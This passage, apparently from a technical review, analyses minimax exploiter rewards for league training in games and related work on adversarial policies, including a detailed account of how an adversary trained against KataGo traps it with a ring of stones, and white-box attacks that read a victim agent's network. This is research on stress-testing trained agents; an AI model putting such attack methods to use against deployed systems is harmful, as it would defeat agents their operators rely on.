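The count could also overstate the minimax exploiter's lead. After the first generation, each league's exploiters face a different main agent, and a main agent that learns badly is easier to beat. This probably doesn't explain the lead, since the main agent from the minimax exploiter's league went on to beat the other three in direct matches. Still, a cleaner test would be to train several exploiters of each type against the same frozen For Honor agent, as in the Boxing experiment.

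The number of converged exploiters doesn't show how many weaknesses they found. Bairamian and colleagues treat each one as a new counter-strategy. The main agent has to beat every earlier exploiter before the next one starts, so repeating an old strategy exactly should fail. But a slight variation might succeed, and the study doesn't measure how much the exploiters' strategies differed.

The comparison with hand-made rewards is less conclusive than the one with the vanilla exploiter. Bairamian and colleagues don't give the size of the bonus or penalty per hit, or say whether they tried other sizes. They also didn't test an exploiter that received both, an obvious choice for a game that ends when one side runs out of health. The minimax reward beat two simple hand-made rewards, but a more carefully designed one might have done better.

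### The longer run

Bairamian and colleagues also compared the minimax and vanilla exploiters over more than 100 hours. The minimax league produced 16 converged exploiters, 23% more than the vanilla league's 13. They describe this as a single longer training session, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

If the longer run started like the 24-hour runs, the minimax league's whole lead came from the first day. The minimax league would have produced 11 exploiters that day and five more in the remaining three days or so. The vanilla league would have produced at most eight on the first day, and therefore at least five more by the end.

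Both leagues also slowed sharply. In the minimax league, a generation took a little over two hours on average during the first day and about 15 hours afterwards. Some of the slowdown may arise because the main agent has to reach 85% against a growing pool. But it is also consistent with the StarCraft II leagues, where exploiters had increasing trouble. On this evidence, the method reduces the training that early exploiters need but doesn't prevent the later slowdown.

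For a studio whose game changes every day, the early exploiters may matter most. A league that produces 11 of them in 24 hours on one game machine and two GPUs is affordable. That time apparently doesn't include the main agent's initial training against the scripted fighters, which a studio might have to repeat after a large change to the game.

### Other learners and other laboratories

In the experiments, the minimax reward helped a deep Q-network that started from random weights, which is probably the kind of learner that benefits most. The advantage might be smaller for algorithms that use the final result to update many earlier steps at once, or for exploiters first trained to imitate human play, as AlphaStar's were. Nobody appears to have tested either case.

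Bairamian and colleagues don't explain how they chose α, which was different in three of the four games and ranged from 0.005 to 0.1. If they tried several values in each game and reported the best, the minimax exploiter had an advantage over the ordinary learner, which has no α to adjust. A developer with a new game would also need time to find a good value, and the reported training times don't appear to include this search.

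In all four experiments, both players have the same abilities. In many games they don't, and For Honor itself has fighters with different moves. Bairamian and colleagues expect the method to suit such games because it requires no knowledge of the main agent's moves. The exploiter uses only a number that rates the main agent's position, and that number is available whichever fighter the exploiter plays. They name such games as their next step but report no results for them.

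As of October 2026, no one else appears to have replicated any of the four experiments. Bairamian and colleagues said they would release their code for Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect 4 and the two-player version of Boxing, but it does not seem to be public. Other researchers could rebuild these three experiments without it, since the games are simple and the networks small, but they would have to guess some settings, such as the learning rate and whether α multiplies the downward shift. The For Honor experiment is much harder to repeat, because it depends on Ubisoft's own interface to the game.

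*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* takes another approach to improving exploiters. It gives AlphaStar-style exploiters explicit goals and reports that they become much better at finding weaknesses. There seems to be no published comparison between these exploiters and minimax exploiters, so it isn't known which would find a weakness sooner with the same amount of computing.

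## Can the main agent's estimate lead the exploiter to its blind spots?

A developer gains most from an exploiter that beats the main agent in positions the main agent rates as safe. The minimax reward makes these blind spots harder to find because it penalizes the exploiter in proportion to the main agent's value estimate, which is high there even though the main agent can lose. The reward therefore steers the exploiter towards weaknesses that the estimate already reflects.

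### Why the estimate goes wrong

The estimate predicts how well the main agent will do against the opponents it met in training. Even if it predicts this perfectly, it can be badly wrong about the exploiter. Suppose the main agent reached a position thousands of times, and its opponents found the right defence in 5% of those games and lost the rest. The position is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 to the main agent, and a well-trained network predicts 0.9. Against an exploiter that always finds the defence, the same position is worth −1. The error grows as the exploiter gets better at defending, and a frozen network can't correct it.

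One alternative is to learn a new estimate for the exploiter. *Nash-DQN-Exploiter*, an algorithm described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains a separate network to predict how the main player's current policy would do against the best response to it. This is the right estimate for finding blind spots, but the network has to learn it during training, whereas the main agent's estimate is available from the start.

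The main agent's value estimate can also be wrong in positions it rarely visited, because its network has little data there and extrapolates from similar positions. If the estimate is too low, the minimax reward draws the exploiter to a position that is no real danger to the main agent. The exploiter loses there and learns to go elsewhere. If the estimate is too high, the reward steers the exploiter away, so it may never discover the mistake.

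Self-play tends to leave these overconfident guesses uncorrected. Suppose the network wrongly rates a position as winning for White. Both players use the same network, so the copy playing Black avoids the position, and neither copy learns that Black wins there. An exploiter that followed the estimate closely would avoid the same positions. The comparison agent that ignores everything after its immediate reward is the extreme case. Unless its move ends the game, it can only prefer the moves that the main agent's network rates as best for it. Bairamian and colleagues found that this agent did as well as the minimax exploiter in Tic-Tac-Toe, where the evaluation is exact, but its average score in Connect 4 fell to about −0.75.

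The "max" in the reward formula adds an upward bias. Suppose the main agent has two actions that are both truly worth 0, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The larger prediction is +0.1 unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The maximum averages 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05, although the true maximum is 0. With 36 such actions, the number in For Honor, at least one prediction is almost certain to be too high, so the average is close to 0.1. The bias is smaller when a few actions are clearly better than the rest.

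A double Q-function reduces overestimation while the main agent learns, but the minimax reward reintroduces it by taking a new maximum over the finished network's predictions. This bias grows with the noise in the predictions, which is probably largest in unfamiliar positions, so it adds to the penalty for going there. If the bias were the same size everywhere, it wouldn't change which of two equally long routes the exploiter prefers.

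### An illustration with two routes

This example uses invented numbers to show how an overconfident estimate can change the exploiter's choice. The exploiter has two possible routes. On each, it makes ten moves that earn the added reward, then the game ends and it receives the game's own reward. The example leaves out discounting and the downward shift.

Route A leads to a small advantage that the main agent estimates correctly. Route B goes through a blind spot, where the main agent's estimate is close to a certain win for itself but the exploiter always wins.

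| | Main agent's estimate at each step | Exploiter's true result | Total minimax reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 + 10 × 0.2α = 0.2 + 2α |
| Route B | +0.9 | +1 | 1 − 10 × 0.9α = 1 − 9α |

The exploiter prefers route B only if

1 − 9α > 0.2 + 2α,

which means that α must be below 0.8 / 11, or about 0.073. With α = 0.1, the value used for Tic-Tac-Toe, route A earns 0.4 and route B earns 0.1. An exploiter that knew both routes perfectly would still choose the one that wins less. With α = 0.01, as in Connect 4 and For Honor, route B earns 0.91 and route A earns 0.22, so the exploiter makes the right choice.

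The downward shift doesn't change the threshold here, because the two routes are equally long and it lowers their rewards by the same amount. But setting a trap may take longer than gaining an ordinary advantage. If route B needed 30 moves instead of 10, it would earn 1 − 27α without the shift, and α would have to be below about 0.028.

### The case for using it anyway

The estimate can help an exploiter reach a blind spot even if it doesn't show where the blind spot is. An exploiter that starts from random weights makes so many ordinary mistakes that it loses long before it can exploit a blind spot. In For Honor, for example, it first has to learn to survive a sword fight. The main agent has encountered plenty of ordinary mistakes, so its estimate should be fairly accurate about them and can help the exploiter stop making them sooner.

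The game's own reward can also outweigh a wrong estimate. Once the exploiter has won along route B several times, its Q-function includes those wins, and at α = 0.01 the ten penalties reduce their value by only 0.09. But until it first reaches the end of route B, it receives only penalties there, 0.009 for each move, while each move on route A earns 0.002. An exploiter that picks 1% of its moves at random will rarely play a long sequence it rates as worse.

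An ordinary exploiter has a similar problem once it learns that route A earns 0.2, because it then has little reason to try anything else. The minimax reward makes this worse, though the downward shift may partly compensate by encouraging exploration.

The experiments with minimax exploiters don't show which effect is larger. The Connect 4 opponent's evaluation is imperfect but not overconfident, so it never rates a position that the exploiter could win as worse for the exploiter than an even one. The speedup in Connect 4 therefore shows that an estimate with many gaps can help, but not whether a confidently wrong one can.

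In Atari Boxing and For Honor, the minimax exploiters learned to win even though the estimates came from trained networks, which can be overconfident. Bairamian and colleagues don't report the main agents' estimates during the games those agents lost, so the exploiters may have found blind spots or used weaknesses that the estimates already reflected.

The minimax league's lead in For Honor seems to have come entirely from the first day, perhaps partly because the exploiters mostly used weaknesses that the main agent's estimate reflected. As the main agent fixed those weaknesses, blind spots would make up a growing share of the ones that remained, and the estimate would become less useful to the exploiter. But the pattern could also be due to chance.

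### The attack on KataGo

The best evidence of how a strong program's estimate behaves in a blind spot comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained exploiters, which they call adversaries, against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

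KataGo learned by self-play. For any position, its network outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each next move, and a value, which predicts its chance of winning. KataGo usually combines the network with a tree search that looks at possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that 128 visits per move are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

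The adversary started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it. An untrained adversary would almost never beat the full program, so it first faced an early version and moved on to a stronger one when it won more than half of its games. After it reached the latest network, Wang and colleagues gradually increased KataGo's search and raised the required win rate to 75%.

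The adversary chose its moves with a tree search that used both players' networks. Whenever the search reached a position with KataGo to move, it drew the move from KataGo's policy. On the adversary's turns, it picked among moves suggested by the adversary's network, partly by comparing the average values of the positions that followed. These averages include only finished games and positions with the adversary to move, which implies that the values came from the adversary's network. The adversary could therefore anticipate KataGo's replies, but it didn't use KataGo's evaluation. A minimax exploiter, by contrast, uses the opponent's evaluation without explicitly predicting the opponent's moves.

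The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points. A Go game ends when both players pass, so the adversary then passed and won. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which won in a different way.

| KataGo's search | Passing rule | Games | Second adversary's win rate |
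|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

Training the second adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary still ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by letting KataGo surround a small group of stones with a closed ring, then slowly surrounding that ring from outside and capturing it. A Go expert on the team learned this strategy from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games with it against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

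The expert also analysed a typical game, in which the adversary opened so badly that KataGo's predicted chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. At move 74, the adversary began to surround KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved them and won by a huge margin with a move that a human beginner might find.

### KataGo's confidence while it was losing

In the games the second adversary won, KataGo's predicted chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game. It often didn't fall until one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's predictions changed much more slowly and were less confident.

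In each of 250 games between the first adversary and KataGo without search, KataGo's value output after its last move gave KataGo more than a 99.5% chance of winning. KataGo won three of those games, or 1.2%. It predicted a win by about 135 points on average when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. A neural network can therefore learn to judge these positions correctly if it trains on the right games.

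Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo misjudged the first adversary's games because they were very different from its self-play games. The same explanation fits the second adversary, since closed rings are very rare in normal play. They tested whether the ring causes the error by changing one or two stones to break it, which left the rest of the game almost unaffected. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the positions with and without the ring very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the empty points around the ring several times, which makes the stones look safer than they are.

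Self-play may be why KataGo never learned to correct this error. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a strong Go program with a different type of neural network and found that it had the same weakness. They consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent that reasons the same way gives a program little reason to explore. Bias from taking a maximum over Q-values can't explain the error, since KataGo's value output directly predicts its chance of winning.

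### What this suggests for minimax exploiters

No one seems to have published a test of the minimax reward on KataGo, or of whether the reward hides blind spots in any other game. Any conclusion about minimax exploiters drawn from the Go attack is therefore an inference.

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a 99% chance of winning is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists six of the second adversary's wins against KataGo at 10 million visits. These games lasted 306 to 384 moves, so the adversary made roughly 150 to 190 moves in each. With α = 0.01 and no discounting or shift, 150 penalties of 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 add up to about 1.5, which is more than the reward of 1 for winning.

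An ordinary loss of the same length would bring nearly the same total penalty, because KataGo's estimate is also high when it really is winning. An exploiter that had already learned the trap would therefore still get more reward from using it than from losing normally. The penalties would be a greater obstacle while the exploiter was still looking for the trap. Playing a bad opening and giving up territory raise KataGo's estimate, so the exploiter would be penalized more for these moves than for sound ones. It would receive the reward that makes up for those penalties only after completing the trap.

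Even without such a penalty, Wang and colleagues' adversary took a long time to find the trap. It started to beat KataGo's latest network consistently after about 220 million training steps, by capturing large groups that usually weren't rings. The ring became its main strategy at around 270 million steps, and it needed nearly 500 million to beat opponents that searched. Its early wins came against a weak version of KataGo that misjudged many kinds of positions. A minimax exploiter could also start against weaker opponents, which would give it real wins to learn from before it faced the full main agent.

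A developer could also try to get a better estimate from the same network by adding search. Wang and colleagues looked at ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, about 300 times as much search, it found a winning move in eight of them. An exploiter that used evaluations from the deeper search might be rewarded rather than penalized for setting the trap. But more search might not be enough against the fully trained adversary. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

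The problem may be smaller in a league than in the Go attack. KataGo learned from games against itself, but a league's main agent also trains against earlier exploiters, so it should have seen more unusual positions. A direct test would be to train two adversaries against the same versions of KataGo, one with the minimax reward and one without, and compare how much training each needs to find the ring.

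## How strongly should the exploiter follow the estimate?

If the proxy weight α is too low, the exploiter learns almost as slowly as an ordinary one. If it is too high, the exploiter pursues positions that the main agent rates as bad, rather than wins. A suitable α depends on the length of the game, because the exploiter receives the estimate at every step.

### The two extremes

At α = 0, the exploiter has no misleading estimate to follow, but it also gets no feedback until the game ends.

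At the other extreme, the comparison agent that Bairamian and colleagues call γ-0 ignores everything after its immediate reward. It uses α = 1 and a discount of 0 for its own learning, while the γ in the reward formula stays at 0.995. The training program can compute the agent's learning target right after each move, so no result has to propagate back from the end of the game.

γ-0 matched the minimax exploiter in Tic-Tac-Toe, where copying the exact values is enough, but collapsed to about −0.75 in Connect 4. If draws were rare, it lost about seven games in eight there.

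Bairamian and colleagues take this collapse as evidence that the evaluation is imperfect. The evaluation is imperfect, because they deliberately limited the search, but that alone doesn't explain such a low score. γ-0 picks its move by comparing the opponent's three-move searches from the positions that could follow. If it had those exact values, it would detect forced wins and losses one move further ahead than the opponent does, and it should at least match the opponent.

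The network therefore probably approximated the evaluation poorly. The search returns 0 for most positions, and the exceptions depend on exact arrangements of discs, which a network may not recognise in new positions. An agent that looks further ahead can steer towards familiar positions, but γ-0 has no preference among level positions, so it keeps reaching new ones.

The two Connect 4 results show that an evaluation can speed up learning at a weight of 0.01 even though an agent that relies on it alone fails. They don't show at what weight between 0.01 and 1 the agent starts to fail. They also don't separate the effect of the high weight from that of the missing look-ahead, since γ-0 changed both. Because γ-0 was tested only on the two board games, the study provides no similar check on the trained networks' estimates in Atari Boxing and For Honor.

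The agents in the board games probably trained without the downward shift. With α = 1 and the shift, a move to a level position would earn −0.995 and a move that loses at once would earn −1. A network could easily miss that difference, yet the agent succeeded in Tic-Tac-Toe. The shift was also unnecessary in both games, because their positions can't repeat. If the agents did train without it, the shift can't explain the speedup in Connect 4.

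### Counting one forecast many times

γ-0 uses each forecast of the remaining game once, in place of everything that follows. The minimax exploiter receives a fraction of a new forecast at every step, on top of the real result.

Suppose the exploiter has n more moves that earn the added reward, the main agent's estimate is v after each of them, and the estimate is correct. The exploiter can then expect a result of −v. Without discounting or the shift, its expected total is

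−v − αnv = −(1 + αn)v.

After n moves, the repeated forecasts together weigh αn times as much as the result. They reach the same weight as the result after ten moves if α = 0.1, and after a hundred moves if α = 0.01.

The added rewards give an exploiter a reason to make games longer or shorter, which it can often do. If all games were equally long, repeating a correct forecast would do no harm, because it would multiply every total by the same number.

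### Stalling and giving up

The following figures are calculations from the reward formula, not experimental results. They use rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with γ = 0.995. The rewards of ±10 in For Honor would give the same thresholds, because the estimates and the shift would also be ten times as large.

An exploiter without the downward shift may gain by stalling, depending on α. Suppose it can either win now or stay in positions that the main agent values at −0.9. Delaying the win by one step reduces the win's discounted value by 1 − γ = 0.005.

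| α | Added reward per extra step | Cost of delaying the win | Total from stalling forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0896 | 0.005 | 17.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.0045 | 0.005 | 0.9 |

An immediate win is worth 1. Stalling is worth more than that when α is above about 0.0056, as it is at 0.1 and 0.01 but not at 0.005. Without the shift, only one of the four values in the study, the one for Atari Boxing, would have made stalling worth less than an immediate win.

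The shift removes this incentive but creates the opposite one. If α multiplies the shift, as the For Honor results suggest, each step carries a penalty of αγ(1 + v), where v is the main agent's estimate. If α didn't multiply the shift, the penalty for every step would be about as large as the penalty for losing the duel, and an exploiter could hardly have learned to win 85% of the time.

Now suppose the main agent values the position at 0.9, which means −0.9 for the exploiter. The exploiter can lose at once and receive −1, or it can play n more steps and then win with probability p. Playing on is better only if

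γⁿ(2p − 1) − 1.9αγ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) > −1.

The first term is the discounted average result, and the second is the sum of the penalties over n steps. With ten steps and α = 0.1, the penalties total about 1.85, so the exploiter should keep playing only if its chance of winning is above 95%. With α = 0.01, they total about 0.18, and the chance of winning only has to be above 7%.

| Steps left | Chance of winning needed at α = 0.005 | At α = 0.01 | At α = 0.1 |
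|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 7% | 95% |
| 20 | 5% | 15% | never worth playing on |
| 50 | 13% | 40% | never worth playing on |
| 100 | 29% | 90% | never worth playing on |

An exploiter with α = 0 would always keep playing. Discounting makes a loss ten steps later worth −0.95 instead of −1, so delaying even a certain loss increases the exploiter's return.

When the estimate is accurate, the developer loses little if the exploiter gives up, since at a value of 0.9 the exploiter has only about a 5% chance of winning. Giving up does more harm when the main agent is overconfident. At α = 0.1, an exploiter with a true 90% chance of completing a trap within ten steps would still prefer to lose. At α = 0.01, it would play on even if the trap took 50 steps, but at 100 steps it would be close to indifferent.

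These thresholds overstate the problem in games where a player can't lose at will. A For Honor fighter that stops defending itself still has to wait for the opponent to wear down its health, and it receives a penalty for each decision in the meantime. The incentive to lose early didn't stop the minimax exploiters in For Honor from learning to win. It may have slowed their early learning, since a new exploiter loses almost every duel and spends most of its time in positions that the main agent rates highly.

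### Rewarding changes in the estimate

Reward designers met the problem of endless circling long before minimax exploiters. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows the same mistake in a toy problem where every move has a reward of −1, moving towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. One move forward and one move back together earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

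The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give every position s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to the next position s′. On the bicycle, each move towards the goal would still earn a bonus of 3, but each move away would now cost an extra 3, so going back and forth would gain nothing.

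Over a whole game, the potentials of the intermediate positions cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at each later move. If the final position has a potential of 0, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. The Q-values of all actions in a position change by the same amount, so the best action stays the best for any potential, even a very inaccurate one.

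An exploiter could use the main agent's estimate in this way. Let U be the estimate after the exploiter's current move and U_prev the one after its previous move. The potential-based reward would be

r(s, a) − αγ(1 − d)U + αU_prev.

This reward differs from the unshifted minimax reward only in its last term, which offsets the previous forecast. That term needs no extra network evaluation, because the training program has already computed U_prev.

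The earlier lost Tic-Tac-Toe game, in which O answers the corner opening on the edge, shows the difference. With α = 0.1 and no shift, O's three moves earn the following rewards.

| Reward | First move | Second move | Third move | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.990 |
| Minimax | −0.0995 | −0.0995 | −1 | −1.189 |
| Potential-based | −0.0995 | 0.0005 | −0.9 | −0.990 |

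The potential-based reward penalises the mistake as promptly as the minimax reward does, but it applies the penalty only once and cancels it at the end of the game. The exploiter would have no reason to stall or give up, and in the example with two routes it would choose the winning trap at any α. At α = 0.01, a trap of 150 moves in positions that the main agent values at 0.98 would bring a penalty of about 0.01 before the game ends, compared with about 1.5 under the minimax reward.

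Bairamian and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues and acknowledge that their own reward can change the best policy, but they don't compare it with a potential-based one. A potential-based reward might help the exploiter less. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it leads to the same learning updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial Q-values. The exploiter would therefore start from the estimate and gradually replace it with what it learns from experience. That is desirable in a blind spot, but the exploiter would still have to look a long way ahead to learn about long games.

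### Shortening the look-ahead

A different remedy lets the estimate replace part of the look-ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a heuristic h, a rough guess of each position's value, and change both the reward and the learner's discount:

- new reward = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γh(s′)
- new discount = λγ.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the agent solves the original problem. At λ = 0, it considers only its current move and relies on the heuristic for everything after it.

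If h is the main agent's estimate with the sign reversed and α = 1 − λ, the new reward is the unshifted minimax reward. In a turn-based game, the match is approximate, because the main agent evaluates the position before it replies and the exploiter's next turn comes after that reply. Cheng and colleagues also lower the discount as the heuristic gains weight, whereas the minimax exploiter keeps it at 0.995. A discount of δ corresponds to a look-ahead of roughly 1/(1 − δ) moves.

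| α | Discount in the minimax study | Discount in the heuristic-guided method | Look-ahead in the heuristic-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 200 moves |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 100 moves |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 67 moves |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.896 | 10 moves |
| 1 | 0 (the γ-0 agent) | 0 | 1 move |

The two methods agree at both ends, and γ-0 is the heuristic-guided method at λ = 0. In between, the lower discount prevents the repeated counting. If γ is 1 and the heuristic is the same number h for n steps, the agent's total is

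(1 − λⁿ)h + λⁿ × result.

The two weights add up to 1, so the total is an average of the forecast and the result, however long the game lasts. This removes the incentive to stall. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.995 and positions worth 0.9 to the exploiter, stalling forever would give a total of about 0.86, less than the 1 for winning at once. The exploiter wouldn't need the downward shift, so it also wouldn't have the incentive to lose early that the shift creates.

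The lower discount doesn't protect an exploiter from an overconfident main agent, though, because it makes late results count for less, and the reward from a trap comes late. In the two-route example, the exploiter would choose the blind spot only if α were below about 0.053, compared with about 0.073 under the minimax reward.

Cheng and colleagues describe the choice of λ as a trade-off between two sources of error. One is regret, the loss from not having fully solved the modified problem. A shorter look-ahead makes that problem easier, so regret shrinks faster with a limited amount of training. The other is bias, the loss from solving a modified problem instead of the real one, which grows with the weight on a bad heuristic. If the heuristic is within ε of the true best values everywhere, apart from a constant offset, the bias is at most

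ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.995, this limit is about 9ε at α = 0.01 and about 440ε at α = 0.1. Actual errors may be far smaller than these worst cases for the heuristic-guided method, but the increase suggests that a high weight can greatly magnify a flaw in the estimate.

The direction of the error also matters, because part of the bias comes from heuristics that are too low along the best policy's path. A blind spot produces this error, since the reversed estimate is far too low there. The theory favours cautious heuristics, which don't overrate positions, but only when the data behind them cover the positions the best policy visits, and a main agent has few games from its blind spots.

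Elsewhere, a heuristic can be quite inaccurate and still help, as long as it ranks positions correctly. Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this on a row of ten positions where the best policy is always to move right. A heuristic from a random player predicted low returns, but its values followed the same trend as the true ones, and the agent found the best policy with λ at 0.5 or less. A heuristic from a short-sighted player misled the agent at λ = 0.5, and the agent recovered only as λ approached 1, even though that player scored better than the random one from the starting position. For an exploiter, a main agent that exaggerates all its advantages is therefore less harmful than one that mistakes a lost position for a won one.

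Cheng and colleagues tested each method on simulated robots with 30 seeds. When a robot arm was rewarded only for reaching its target, the heuristic-guided agent learned much faster than an ordinary one, while potential-based rewards barely helped. On the four other tasks, which had frequent rewards, a heuristic learned from earlier data also sped up training, though the gain on one was small and the agent may have ended up with a worse solution on another. Potential-based rewards did worse than the original reward on these four tasks. Cheng and colleagues think this is partly because potential-based rewards don't shorten the agent's long look-ahead, and partly because they change the size of the rewards, to which the learning algorithm is sensitive.

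On one of the robots, a hopping leg, the best setting was a nearly constant λ of 0.95, which gives the heuristic a weight of 0.05. Performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98. The 0.05 weight is within the minimax study's range, but the robots had no opponent and their heuristic came from data on the same task, so this result doesn't show which weight would suit a main agent's estimate.

### Choosing a weight in practice

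In the minimax study, α tends to be smaller in longer games. In Tic-Tac-Toe, at most four of the exploiter's moves earn the added reward, so at α = 0.1 the added rewards total at most 0.4 times the reward for the result. In Connect 4, each player has 21 discs, so at α = 0.01 the total is at most about 0.2 times the reward for the result. The low weights and short games leave the exploiter little room to stall or give up.

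The balance could be very different in For Honor, where an agent can make up to ten decisions a second. A 30-second duel could contain as many as 300 decisions, so at α = 0.01 and without discounting, the forecasts would weigh up to three times as much as the result. The true figure is lower because the game rejects many decisions during animations. Bairamian and colleagues don't report how long the duels lasted, but the exploiters' success suggests either that the main agent's estimates were good enough to be weighted this heavily or that the duels were short.

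The study reports no results for the same experiment run with several values of α, so we don't know how carefully a developer has to set it. The choice would hardly matter if every value from 0.002 to 0.05 worked equally well in For Honor, but if only values near 0.01 worked, a studio would need to repeat the search whenever a change to the game made duels longer or shorter.

Bairamian and colleagues also report no schedule that lowers α during training. Cheng and colleagues use a schedule as a standard part of their method, raising λ towards 1 so that the heuristic guides the agent at first and then fades out. An exploiter could likewise start with a high α while it learns to avoid ordinary mistakes and finish at 0, when only wins count. Stalling and giving up would then no longer increase its reward. The training program would have to store the main agent's estimate separately from the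 game's reward and combine the two each time it draws a step from memory, because a stored combined reward would still use the old α.

A schedule wouldn't guarantee that the exploiter finds a blind spot. By the time α reached 0, the exploiter might have settled on a weakness that the estimate reflected, and further training would be unlikely to move it to another.

The weight could also depend on the opponent. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, train a poker program that has to exploit weak opponents without becoming easy to exploit itself. Its training mixes two goals: imitating a Nash equilibrium, which is safe against everybody, and playing the best response to the current opponent. The weight on equilibrium play is

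λ(ε) = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40),

where ε here is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand. The weight on exploitation is 1 − λ. It is 0.65 against a perfect player, about 0.78 at an exploitability of 0.15, and 1 from 0.40 upwards.

Against twelve test opponents, the program won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did with the same cards. Against an equilibrium opponent, it did 0.050 worse than that player. A version that always aimed for the best response gained about as much (0.102) but scored −0.101 against the equilibrium opponent. A version with a fixed weight of 0.5 on each goal lost its advantage over the weaker opponents. The comparison is rough because both fixed versions also skipped the program's separate first training phase and played fewer test hands.

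This weight balances profit against safety, but an exploiter doesn't need to play safely. For a minimax exploiter, it would be more useful to measure how accurate the main agent's estimate is. A league already has the data for a first check, since the main agent has played many games against earlier exploiters. If it lost many games in which its estimate had been high, the next exploiter should use a lower α. This check can only reveal blind spots that earlier exploiters found.

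## What other uses can an adversary make of its opponent's internals?

The minimax reward makes the main agent's value estimate part of the exploiter's goal, so an error in the estimate changes which positions the exploiter pursues. An exploiter can also use the main agent's network without changing its goal, for example by taking the estimate as an extra input. Researchers studying attacks on trained agents have tried this and several related ideas. They usually call the exploiter an adversary and its frozen opponent the victim.

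*White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, 2022) lets the adversary read the victim's network during play. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a second value network to predict the victim's rewards. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) trains an imitator of the victim to predict its next move.

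| Method | Information about the victim | Where it enters learning | Needed after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax reward | Q-values | Reward | No |
| Reading the network | Value estimate, action probabilities or internal activity | Input | Yes |
| Second value network | Rewards | A separately learned value, which the adversary tries to lower | No |
| Imitator | Observations, moves and rewards | A predicted move, used as an input | Yes, the observations |

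### Reading the victim's network during play

Casper and colleagues tested their method in Google Research Football, a simulated game in which two agents each control a team of 11. An agent sees simple maps of the players and the ball and chooses from 19 actions. It earns 1 for scoring a goal, loses 1 for conceding one, and earns 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch it advances the ball.

They first trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each. A victim spent the first half of its training against a scripted bot, with a bonus for varied play, and the second half against another trained agent, with a penalty for unpredictable play. Four types of adversary then trained against these victims for 50 million steps, starting from random weights:

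- a black-box adversary, which saw only the game
- an action-and-value adversary, which also saw the victim's value estimate and the probability of each of its actions
- a latent adversary, which saw the activity of the last layer of the victim's network instead
- a full adversary, which saw all of these.

All three white-box types learned faster than the black-box adversary and ended with better results. The two that read internal activity did best, performing as well after 5 million steps as the black-box adversary did after 50 million. The improvements are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 for the action-and-value adversary, 0.00001 for the latent one and 0.00002 for the full one).

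The experiment doesn't show how much the value estimate contributed, because no adversary saw it without the action probabilities. Casper and colleagues expected the value estimate to make it easier for the adversary to learn its own value, and the action probabilities to hint at the victim's next move. Both football teams act at the same time, and the victims' training had pushed them towards predictable play, so the probabilities may have come close to revealing each move in advance, which alone could explain the gain. The latent adversary doesn't separate the two effects either, because the victim's network computes both its value and its actions from the layer that this adversary reads.

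Access to the victim's internals speeds up an adversary's learning, but it doesn't raise the best result the adversary could achieve. The victim computes its value, probabilities and internal activity from the state of the game, which the adversary sees too. A black-box adversary could therefore learn to predict all of them, given enough training and a large enough network. Its lower score after 50 million steps shows only that it had learned less by then.

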